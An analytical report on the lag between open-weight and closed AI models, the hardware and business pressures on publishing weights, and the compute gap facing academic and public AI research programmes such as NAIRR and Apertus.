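The lag then grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. If a developer publishes a new model every *T* days, and each is ℓ days behind when it comes out, then

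$$\text{average lag} = \ell + \frac{T}{2}$$

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro about 100 days after Kimi K3. Unless another open-weight model overtook K3 in between, the lag rose from 95 days to 195 before falling to 64, and averaged about 145. The same scores therefore give a lag of about three months when measured at K3's release, but nearly five months when averaged over the time until K3.1 Pro's release.

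Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and therefore has some statistical uncertainty. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When it required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

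This tolerance greatly changes the measured lag for Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so on a strict comparison K2.6 was at least five months behind. If differences of under three points count as ties, the first closed model ahead of K2.6 was Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 155.3 on 5 February, so the lag was about two and a half months.

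The earlier study by Epoch AI, from October 2025, found an average lag of about three months (3.5 before rounding). The two results don't show that the lag then grew by a month, because the earlier study averaged over levels of capability instead of days, and its 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months includes the later result. The lag also varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, whereas in mid-2024 Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

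### Public tests, private tests and hidden models

Open-weight models are further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. One way to measure the lag is to count the months between a closed model first passing a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, and an open-weight model passing the same score. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several such thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 passed them 4.3 months later. By this measure, open-weight models in spring 2026 were four to six months behind on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on eight private ones. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

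The likely reason is that developers can let a public test's questions into the training data or build exercises that closely resemble them. Closed developers can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably do it more. CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 also fits this explanation, since two of the nine benchmarks behind it used questions that outsiders had not seen.

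Private tests are also biased. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Few benchmarks test every important model, so estimates of the gap also depend on judging whether an untested model would have passed a threshold sooner. The true gap on private tests may therefore be somewhat smaller than eight to ten months, but hosting faults would have to be common to explain a difference of four months.

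The lag also varies with the ability tested. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with closed models in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4's 157 in March and GPT-5.5's 162 in April, and that the best closed models had since reached 171. They warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 in August, when it was about four or five months behind, so part of the six to seven months comes from waiting for the next open-weight model.

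The UK's AI Security Institute gets a similar result from its own tests. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in July, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On three newer tests, which simulate computer networks for a model to attack, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5, which was five months old when K3.1 Pro's weights were released.

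These counts can include only models that outsiders can test. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they suppose for the sake of argument, the public waited another 114 days for Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after its release, which would be 289 days after Anthropic had such a model privately. That overstates the difference between the companies, because Amazon also needed time between training Ergo and publishing it. The release date is the right starting point for a member of the public, but the longer figure is closer to the truth for someone worried about what a company can do before anybody else.

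| Tests | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 without ties |
| Nine public benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | Spring 2026 | 8 to 10 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 only | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI's cyber tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
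| Epoch AI's cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months (Chinese), 6 months (American) |

The three-month figure in the last row is accurate for the best open-weight model from any country, measured on a general index a month after the model's release. For unfamiliar problems, a lag of six to ten months is a better guess.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

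Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each beginning when a closed developer found a new way to make models useful, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the closed model that began the era. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, which introduced reasoning in September 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which made long-running agents reliable in November 2025. Counting the first era, in which Llama 3.1 405B overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, they find that the time has halved with each era.

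Three eras are very few for a trend, and the result depends on which model begins each one. On their own tests, GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5, and open-weight models took six months to match it. Open-weight models also began the second era only 12 points behind on the combined score, compared with 36 in the first.

Mozilla finds that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months in METR's time horizons. In its fit, the horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates held, open-weight models would close the remaining gap of 0.8 doublings and overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That is unlikely if they are catching up partly by copying, because there is less to copy as they get closer. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that an open model would reach the frontier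 on that date, but Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind that day.

### What a short lag is worth to users

A lag of a few months matters little for work that a slightly older model can already do. An investor quoted in Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) expects open models eventually to handle 95% of companies' queries. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less and are good enough for many routine tasks. Both men have an interest in the outcome, but their reasoning is sound for jobs such as sorting customer emails.

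The disadvantage is greater for long tasks. If the closed models' horizon doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

$$2^{L/d}$$

With Mozilla's figures, the factor is 1.74. If a closed model has an even chance of finishing a 12-hour job, an open-weight model has the same chance of finishing a job of about seven hours. An eight-month lag would reduce that to a little over four hours. The same lag matters more when progress is faster. If the doubling time fell to three months, a 4.4-month lag would give a factor of 2.8.

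Open models can trail closed ones by more in practical work than on benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and writing short research reports. None of the models reliably met Epoch's standards. The best closed models did fairly well on the well-defined tasks, but the open-weight models struggled even with those. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their tests, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. Downloading a competitor's weights doesn't provide that software.

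Interconnects describes the resulting market as a balance. Open models make a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. People who need those new abilities but rely on open weights will always have to wait for them.

### The hardware for a model of Kimi K3's size

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Very few people own a machine that can hold it. The table shows how much memory each model's weights alone take up and how many 80-gigabyte H100 chips they would fill. It includes Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, for comparison.

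| Storage per parameter | Kimi K3 | H100 chips | Ergo | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 5.6 terabytes | 70 | 2.2 terabytes | 28 |
| One byte | 2.8 terabytes | 35 | 1.1 terabytes | 14 |
| Half a byte | 1.4 terabytes | 18 | 0.55 terabytes | 7 |

Storing parameters in half a byte each can make a model less accurate unless the developer trained it for that format. Running the model also takes memory for the conversations in progress. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so even the most compressed version of K3 needs three servers. At $2.50 per chip-hour, renting those 24 chips all year costs about $526,000. A hospital group or a bank that keeps the servers busy can afford that, but it wouldn't make sense for a programmer who asks a few hundred questions a day.

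Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic to running your own copy of a large model. Many large models use a design called a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. Ergo uses about 55 billion per token, which takes roughly 1.1 × 10¹¹ operations, fewer than Chinchilla. But the server must hold all 1.1 trillion parameters, because the next token may use different ones. This makes such models expensive to run for one person and much cheaper per user when thousands share the server. Most people will therefore use K3 through a hosting company, without the privacy or permanence of their own copy.

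### Catching up with less compute, and the part played by distillation

Open models have matched closed ones with far less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored slightly higher than xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025. Its estimate for Grok 4, which it labels speculative, is 86 times as large. Grok 4's training seems to have been unusually inefficient, however. GPT-5 scored a little higher than either model and took only about 11 times as much compute to train as K2.5. At the 2.8-fold yearly rate used earlier, half a year of algorithmic progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7.

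Distillation could account for some of the rest. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training. It attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would total 17 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Moonshot used to pre-train its earlier Kimi K2. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it could have helped a great deal in post-training, which needs far less data.

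The accusation came five months before Kimi K3 and is not direct evidence about it. *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, from The Decoder, suggests that distillation may explain K3's uneven abilities. In a joint test by AISI and CAISI, K3 was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, although it came close to them on general indices. Distillation would produce this pattern if the closed models refused to write attacks, because K3 would then have had no examples to imitate. But Moonshot may instead have put less effort into this skill. CAISI also based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

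There is also good evidence of Moonshot's own work. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that the company published a new way of connecting a model's layers, which matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, and then used it in K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* attributes the model to steady improvement in data, algorithms and design, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding, which covers the visible parts of websites. A model that only imitated others would not normally surpass them.

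Distillation probably shortens the lag, but nobody has measured by how much. If closed developers got better at blocking it, the first follower would take longer to catch up. Later followers would be less affected, because once a strong open-weight model exists, other developers can distill it without fraudulent accounts, as Nvidia already does. A company could prevent distillation most effectively by keeping its best model private, but then its paying customers couldn't use the model either.

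### Who publishes the weights, and why they might stop

Lambert lists the main open-weight releases since 2023. Of the eight in 2023 and 2024, Meta made four, the French company Mistral two and DeepSeek two. Of the ten from January 2025 to August 2026, Chinese companies made nine and OpenAI made the other, gpt-oss. Lambert chose the releases by judgement, but the list agrees with Raschka's count. Without the Chinese models, the lag on 3 December would have been six months instead of three, and even that figure depends on Ergo, whose weights had been public for two days.

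A sponsor of open models can change course quickly, as Meta did. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter as one of the clearest explanations of the company's openness. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving Llama away did not reduce its income. That reason weakened once Meta wanted to sell AI services, and in April 2026 it offered its new model, Muse Spark, only through its own service. Meta appears to have partly returned to open weights since then. Mozilla wrote in September that a major US laboratory had gone back to open weights, and Lambert's October lecture lists Muse with Llama among the open-weight families.

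Companies that sell closed models have a reason to keep their open ones weaker. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5, and on Epoch AI's index gpt-oss scored 141 and GPT-5 scored 150. Nvidia's and Amazon's interest in selling chips and computing power should last longer than Meta's motives did, but it doesn't require a frontier model. Ergo can bring Amazon business as long as it is the best model cautious American customers will use, even if it is six months behind.

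The Chinese developers have less money of their own. CAISI puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its stock-market value in July 2026 at $65 billion, about 600 times as much. Investors are paying for what they hope the company will become, and widely admired open models help sustain that hope. Open models also reach foreign customers who would never send their data to a Chinese service. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) says that Zhipu rushed out GLM-5.2 on a Saturday, apparently to take advantage of researchers' anger at Anthropic, and that Chinese developers rarely miss such a chance for publicity.

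These companies already withhold or delay the weights of some models. Alibaba offers several of its strongest Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. Moonshot launched K3 as a paid service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so for 11 days customers could get it only from Moonshot. A developer that needed more revenue could extend this period to three months without losing its reputation for openness, and the lag would grow by the same amount.

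Licences offer another way to earn money. K3's $20 million revenue threshold for hosting companies doesn't affect most users, and it lets Moonshot claim a share of what large hosts earn from the model, which could help pay for the next one. It also weakens the competition among hosts that keeps prices down, because Moonshot can refuse a large host an agreement or set the price of one. If a later licence lowered the threshold to $1 million, K3's successor would be open mainly to hobbyists, researchers and companies that run it for themselves.

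### Restrictions in Washington and Beijing

Axios reported that American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind, and that Kimi K3 seemed to prove those estimates wrong. Amodei had given the same range in May, but only for the most dangerous cyber abilities. K3's results did not contradict his estimate, since the model trailed by a wide margin in the government tests of software attacks.

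Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on Chinese models and decided against it. It could still impose one after the next surprising release. A ban could not remove copies already downloaded, but it could stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or building products on them. Those companies would then have to rely on American open weights, which would put them three months further behind, on Raschka's figures. Users in other countries could keep using the Chinese models.

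China could also restrict the supply. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and provides for simpler licensing of open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

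The exemption covers only models that are already public, so the first release of a new model may still need a licence, even if the procedure is simple. The Chinese government currently has good reason to grant one, because open weights win foreign users and make American chip controls look ineffective. It might be less willing to license a model with military uses, or one that a foreign competitor could use to catch up with Chinese companies.

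### How much of the short lag will last

Open developers look able to keep following closed ones closely. The lag stayed short while the leading open-weight developer changed from Meta to DeepSeek and then to Moonshot, which suggests that a short lag doesn't depend on any one company's talent. Once a closed model has shown that something is possible, engineers elsewhere know what to aim for, and reproducing it has taken much less compute than discovering it. A closed developer could lengthen the lag by keeping a model private or finding a method that others can't work out. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), however, Lambert expects the American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead, despite the strength of recent open-weight models.

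The decision to publish is much less secure, because following gets more expensive as the frontier advances. If a follower always needs a tenth of the leader's training budget, its costs grow as fast as the leader's, which Epoch AI estimates grow 3.5-fold a year. Zhipu's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If both trends continued, the share of its revenue spent on training would grow 1.75-fold each year, and investors would have to cover more of the cost. At some point they will probably object to the company giving away its main product.

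Moonshot and Zhipu could withhold the weights of their next models without falling further behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone who wanted new open weights would then depend on Amazon, Nvidia and any other companies that still had a reason to publish them. The current three-month lag between open and closed models therefore depends mostly on current business strategies, and a few decisions by the Chinese government or the companies could double it within one release cycle.

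## Whether research outside the large companies can be sustained

If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, researchers elsewhere could keep using the models they already had, but they would have to train new ones themselves. Universities and non-profit institutes still write most published AI research, and a few of them train good language models from scratch. Their budgets are tiny compared with those of the frontier developers. Whether their work can continue depends on how much they can learn from small models and on who pays for the larger ones.

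### How the compute divide opened

Ahmed and Wahed (2020) used the term "compute divide" for unequal access to computing power among AI researchers. In *The De-democratization of AI*, they looked for its effects in 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. They treat 2012 as the turning point, when a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. This approach, called deep learning, then transformed AI but had much less effect on the rest of computer science.

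Ahmed and Wahed compared ten AI conferences with 47 in other fields. They used the other conferences to estimate how many papers each group of organisations would have published at an AI conference if deep learning had not taken off. The table shows how far the actual numbers differed from that estimate.

| Group | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate | The same, dividing each paper's credit among its authors |
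|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

In the middle column, a paper with authors at Google and Stanford counts once for each group. The two results near zero in that column could be due to chance. The estimates allow for the total size of each conference, so a minus sign means a smaller share of a growing field than expected, not necessarily fewer papers than before.

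Companies increased their conference papers mostly by working with leading universities. Their joint papers with universities rose by 41 per conference a year, while papers by companies alone rose by eight. The top 50 universities took part in 26 of the extra joint papers, and those ranked 301 to 500 took part in four.

The study gives good evidence that the arrival of deep learning caused this split. Ahmed and Wahed found no effect on the large technology companies' share when they tested 2009 as the date of the change, or when they looked at software engineering conferences instead. The evidence that compute was the reason is weaker, because deep learning also made AI more profitable, and companies responded by hiring professors and collecting data. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 academics hired by companies from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Their case for compute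 relies on a text analysis of the papers, which shows that large technology companies published more on deep learning than universities did. Better data or better staff could have produced the same pattern, and Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split only partly to compute.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) took a list of 650 notable models and selected those in the top quarter for training compute at the time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 without partners and universities built one.

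Besiroglu and colleagues also found that universities lost ground fastest in the subfields where papers mentioned compute most. This is a correlation, and they suggest reasons besides money. Universities rarely employ engineers who can run large clusters of chips, and academics may see little scientific interest in small improvements to a well-studied method. Many academics turned to models that companies had released. At NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, 65 papers in 2021 studied or experimented with Google's BERT language model and its variants, over three times as many as in 2019.

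The shift to industry also made research harder for others to check. In a sample of 94 papers that introduced new models, purely academic teams published their code 81% of the time. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that the rate for purely industrial teams was about 32 percentage points lower.

### Four chips and most of the papers

The share of notable models from universities has since fallen almost to nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models in 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, and partnerships and other organisations made the rest. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 and released it as open source for four. The count covers notable models of every size, so it does not directly continue the fall from 65% to 10%, but the direction is the same.

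Yet academic research on large models has grown rapidly. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as GPT and Llama. These papers rose from 2% of all papers at eight leading conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Of the papers studied, about three-quarters had a senior author at a university, and only 13% dealt with pre-training. The rest mostly studied how to adapt or use models that others had already trained.

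Most of this work needs few chips. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median computing power for language-processing papers in 2025 was 1,248 trillion operations a second, the rated speed of four Nvidia A100s, the H100's predecessor.

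Chen and colleagues then asked whether better-equipped researchers have more influence. They collected 13,921 papers from three leading conferences and compared the hardware each one reported with its citations and awards. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the best-equipped fifth of papers accounted for 84–90% of the computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Ten times more capability was associated with a small advantage, a rise of 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation rank among papers from the same year and topic.

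The finding is encouraging for researchers with four chips, but the data leave out ideas that students abandoned for lack of chips and the best results that companies kept secret. Comparing papers within the same topic also hides any tendency for poorer researchers to avoid expensive topics. The comparison covers only the 38.5% of papers that reported both the type and number of their chips. Chen and colleagues show that academics can do influential work with modest equipment, but not that they can study every important question with it.

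### What researchers can do with each kind of access

A closed service is enough for research that uses a model as a tool. Hao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to record the hardware mentioned in thousands of papers. In a sample of 312 papers, it found a GPU count in 116, while two human researchers found one in 172. Chen and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, for a similar task. Anyone can run that model in ten years to check their results, but GPT-4o mini will be available only as long as OpenAI offers it.

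Open weights let researchers change a model and study the effects. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model by reinforcement learning but rewarded its answers at random. Its score on a mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models. Qwen may have been trained on the test questions already, and almost any further training may have brought out what it had memorised. Outsiders can look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but they cannot search its training data, which Alibaba has not published.

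With a fully open model, researchers can rerun part of the training to test how a change affects the result. EleutherAI released Pythia in April 2023 for this purpose. It trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same texts in the same order, and saved 154 copies of each model during training. To study gender stereotypes, the team went back to a late copy, replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the remaining training text, and finished the training. The new models showed less stereotyping on standard tests. Since everything else had stayed the same, the team could conclude that the pronouns caused the difference. Researchers with only the finished weights could have measured the bias but not tested its cause in this way.

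Olmo 3 makes similar work possible on a much more capable model. Ai2 published the model's training data, code and intermediate copies from each stage of training, including the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. Ai2 also removed known test questions from the data, and anyone can check how thoroughly. Users can search the training data for passages that match what the model has written, so if Olmo gets a fact wrong, a researcher may be able to find the page it came from.

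Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a fully open model, did about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It credits this to careful data selection alone, but that can't be the whole explanation, because much of a reasoning model's ability comes from post-training. The comparison is also limited to public benchmarks, and Grok 4 dates from July 2025. Still, a non-profit institute published everything needed to reproduce a model that could compete with some of a large company's results from the same year.

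Some questions can be answered only by training frontier models. DeepMind fitted its 2022 scaling law using smaller models, then had to train a full-sized one, Chinchilla, to confirm the result. A university can propose a better training method and test it on a small model, but only a handful of companies can find out whether it still helps at 10²⁷ FLOP.

The table gives the estimated cost of one final pre-training run for several models. The compute estimates come from the 6ND rule for the first four models and the figure of 10²⁷ FLOP for a current leading model. The costs assume, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour. The last column shows how long the run would take on a typical academic's four chips, if they were H100s with enough memory.

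| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost today | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | $38,000 | 5 months |
| Chinchilla | 5.9 × 10²³ | $1 million | 12 years |
| Olmo 3 32B | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | $2 million | 23 years |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 125 years |
| A leading model in 2026 | 10²⁷ | $1.7 billion | 20,000 years |

These figures leave out salaries, failed runs and the many experiments before a final run, so a whole project costs several times more. Even so, a well-funded institute could afford the research in the first four rows. Chinchilla needed one of the world's richest laboratories in 2022, but its final run would now cost about as much as a good microscope facility.

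### Public computers in the United States

The main American attempt to share compute is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). A government task force proposed it in 2023 at a cost of $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). HPCwire reports that $2.25 billion of this would have gone to the organisations that provide computers and other resources, with $750 million invested every two years to keep up with the state of the art. At the rental price above, $2.25 billion would pay for the compute for 1.3 leading models over the six years.

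The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, started a smaller pilot in January 2024. *The NAIRR Pilot*, an analysis by CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six computing facilities had a combined capacity of about 5,000 H100s. Meta alone planned to have bought 350,000 H100s by the end of that year. The pilot had only part of the facilities' capacity, since they also served other sciences. The Summit supercomputer provided 87.5% of the capacity and was due to close in October 2024.

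CSET put the total compute allocated to AI projects at 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming the chips ran at full speed. In practice, large training jobs reach around 40% of full speed, which would leave 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about enough to train Olmo 3 32B once.

The pilot nevertheless connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one group that is training a model to identify crop pests and plant diseases from photographs, using more than 134 million images with matching text. Such a project needs more compute than a typical university group has, but far less than a frontier model requires.

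Much of the help comes from companies. NSF lists more than 25 private partners, and one of them, the cloud company Voltage Park, promised one million H100 hours, worth $2.5 million at the price used above. Shared equally among 900 teams, those hours would give each team one chip for about six and a half weeks. Donations of this size are useful to a student and cost the industry very little, but companies can stop giving them.

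NSF is turning the pilot into a permanent service. In September 2026 it awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre, which will coordinate providers, build a website for applications and train users. The award does not buy a large new supply of chips. When NSF first advertised the award, Congress had not yet authorised a full-scale NAIRR, according to FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*.

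Regional projects add to the supply of computing. NSF announced a $100 million programme in August 2026 for computing hubs that states, universities, companies and philanthropists would build together. New York already has a shared machine, Empire AI Beta, which the University at Buffalo describes as the most powerful academic research computer in the country (*Empire AI Beta now fully online*, 2026).

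Shared computers do not automatically reach researchers who lack their own. Allen and Taufer report that the most research-intensive American universities accounted for 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023 and about three-quarters of the computing time. Applying takes staff and experience, which richer universities have more of. Grants have also become harder to win. NSF made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 fiscal year, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. Unless a national computing program reserves time for newcomers and helps them apply, it can widen the gap among universities even while narrowing the gap between universities and companies.

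### Europe's supercomputers and Apertus

European governments have bought larger machines and used some of them to train whole models. In 2022 an international group of researchers trained BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, on France's Jean Zay supercomputer. Germany's JUPITER, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. If all of them worked on one job, they could repeat the Apertus run in about eight days. Training a leading model of 2026 would take them more than three years. By then, the training compute of leading models would have grown about 200-fold at the current rate of five times a year.

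The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in February 2025 for sites with around 100,000 chips each. One such site could train a model using 10²⁷ FLOP in nine or ten months if it did nothing else. Governments could therefore pay for a frontier-scale model, but they would have to give one project the computing time that thousands of scientists also want.

Apertus is the best test so far of what a small country can do. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. The developers published the weights, code and methods for rebuilding the training data. They left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI developers not to collect it,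 even text that predated the request.

Training Apertus took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out four months after Apertus and matched Grok 4 on general tests, while Apertus was well behind the best open-weight models of its own time. The Swiss project had enough compute for a final run like Moonshot's, so most of the difference must have other causes. Kimi's mixture-of-experts design made better use of each operation, and Moonshot put much more work into post-training. The Swiss project also followed stricter rules about data. Public projects that want to compete with open-weight companies should therefore spend more on staff, experiments and post-training instead of putting nearly all their money into chips.

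But Apertus has value even if it never catches up. A Swiss court or hospital can find out what data it was trained on, and linguists can study how it learned languages that commercial developers mostly ignore. For these users, knowing the source of the data may matter more than a higher benchmark score.

### Philanthropists and coalitions

Private donors have begun to pay for open research too. Konwinski is spending $100 million of his own money through the Laude Institute, a non-profit he co-founded. *The fight to keep AI research in the open* (Heath, 2026) reports that the institute has given "Slingshot" grants to 15 research teams and backs larger "Moonshot" laboratories, including one led by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. Its board includes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, so it is not entirely separate from the companies it aims to counterbalance.

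Konwinski also wants to stop talented researchers from leaving universities. Heath reports that leading AI companies now pay more than ten times as much as universities, compared with two or three times a decade ago. Foundations can't match those salaries for many people, but they can offer a chance to publish and enough compute to do interesting work, which may persuade researchers who care about both to stay.

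In June 2026 Laude invited researchers, executives and academics to San Francisco for a one-day meeting called Open Frontier. *The AI frontier is closing* (Heath, 2026) describes widespread worry there that a few closed laboratories were gathering too much talent, compute and data. Konwinski told the participants that the frontier "closes through a series of decisions" made by people like them. The meeting may have helped participants find partners, but it did not create a new source of compute.

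In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years to build open models for science, the largest grant aimed directly at fully open language models. The next table compares this and other programmes with Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day.

| Programme | Total | Period | Time for Anthropic to spend as much |
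|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations centre | $35 million | 5 years | 8 hours |
| Laude Institute | $100 million | Not fixed | 22 hours |
| NSF's regional hubs | $100 million | Not fixed | 22 hours |
| Ai2's open models for science | $152 million | 5 years | 34 hours |
| NAIRR as proposed in 2023 | $2.6 billion | 6 years | 24 days |

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap in research, because much of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers. If half of it went to research and training, as at OpenAI in 2025, Laude's money would last almost two days instead of one. Either way, the only programme in the table that could pay for a competing frontier model is the full NAIRR, which the government never funded at that level.

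Coalitions try to sustain open AI development by pooling resources. In Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, the chip maker and other AI companies develop open models together. Nvidia can contribute chips on a scale that no foundation can afford, and the members can share the cost of data and testing. The coalition will probably last as long as open models help Nvidia sell chips, which makes it a better source of models than of independent research.

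Project Tapestry, the shared model that LeCun advises on, depends less on any one company. Its organiser, the AI Alliance, has set up an association that can raise money for it and says members will share compute as well as protected data. The plan is promising, but Tapestry has yet to train a competitive model, and the alliance's account of its July 2026 plans gives no budget, amount of compute or training result.

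### What smaller sums can still buy

A hundred million dollars would pay for the final pre-training of about 50 models like Olmo 3 32B, or over 2,600 like the largest Pythia. Scientists may learn more from the smaller models, because a laboratory could train the same one many times while changing one thing, such as the order of the texts, the share of computer code or the removal of dangerous material. Companies run such experiments too, but often don't publish the results. Researchers can't study everything with small models, though, because some abilities and faults appear only in large ones.

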